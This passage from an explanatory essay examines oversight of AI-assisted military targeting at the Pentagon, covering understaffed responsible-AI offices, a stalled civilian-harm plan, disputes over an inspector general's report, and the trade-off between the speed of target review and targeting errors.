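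Few people are available to help these teams. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI strategy were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The GAO warned that if the council stopped meeting again, the Pentagon might be slow to resolve problems such as inconsistent interpretations of the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The Pentagon agreed to address the vacancies and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

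The plan for reducing civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions, went further before it stalled. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. By the end of September 2025, when everything was due, it had fully completed none of them. Some delays began well before Hegseth took office. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan appeared. In February 2025 the Army secretary proposed abolishing the plan, and some commands stopped work on it without waiting for a decision. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision.

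The inspector general's report has critics on both sides. The Joint Staff asked the inspector general to delete several findings, including that the committee had given inadequate guidance. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage to his field, according to The Intercept. Just Security questions the inspector general's political independence, but says that many of the findings match earlier research by CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict. Just Security also concludes that the Pentagon is violating federal law, whereas the inspector general said only that it might not be complying with a policy the law requires.

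These reviews show how many posts remained unfilled and how many tasks remained unfinished, but not how many errors the missing people would have caught.

### What a slower review costs

Hegseth has replied to calls for more safeguards that moving too slowly is the greater danger. The military case for this view is serious. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, ten times as many as they could have before Maven, according to CSIS. A launcher can fire at a city or a ship while staff are still checking records.

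Careful review also takes more people as the number of targets grows. According to GZERO Media (2026), Katrina Manson says that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 while the ability to cross-check them was eroding. If an analyst spends 15 minutes checking each target, 1,000 targets a day require about 21 analysts working 12-hour shifts, and 5,000 require about 104. A command could hire and train those analysts or nominate fewer targets.

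Delay matters most when the target can move. Suppose a list contains 100 suspected mobile launchers, five of which are really civilian trucks. Another half hour of checking would remove four of the five mistakes, but nine or ten of the real launchers would drive away in that time. A commander who expects the launchers to fire might reasonably strike sooner. If the list contained 100 fixed buildings instead, almost all would still be there half an hour later, although their contents might not be. Staffs can also check fixed buildings before a war begins. Depot 14 and the school at Minab were both fixed sites.

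More checking cannot improve some decisions, because the facts are not in doubt. The essay in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical case in which a senior enemy commander is in a compound near an important cultural site. He is responsible for many deaths, but he is also in secret talks that could lead to a ceasefire, and he is about to leave the compound. The staff has identified him correctly and the strike would be legal. A strike would almost certainly end the talks, but he might escape if the staff waits.

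Wrong strikes can slow a campaign too. Officials from the Joint Staff and combatant commands told the inspector general that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from their normal duties to respond to the harm. They also warned that such errors can damage alliances, increase local resistance and prolong conflicts.

The September hearing opened with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. If Ellison had misread the man's face, his soldiers might have been killed because they held their fire.
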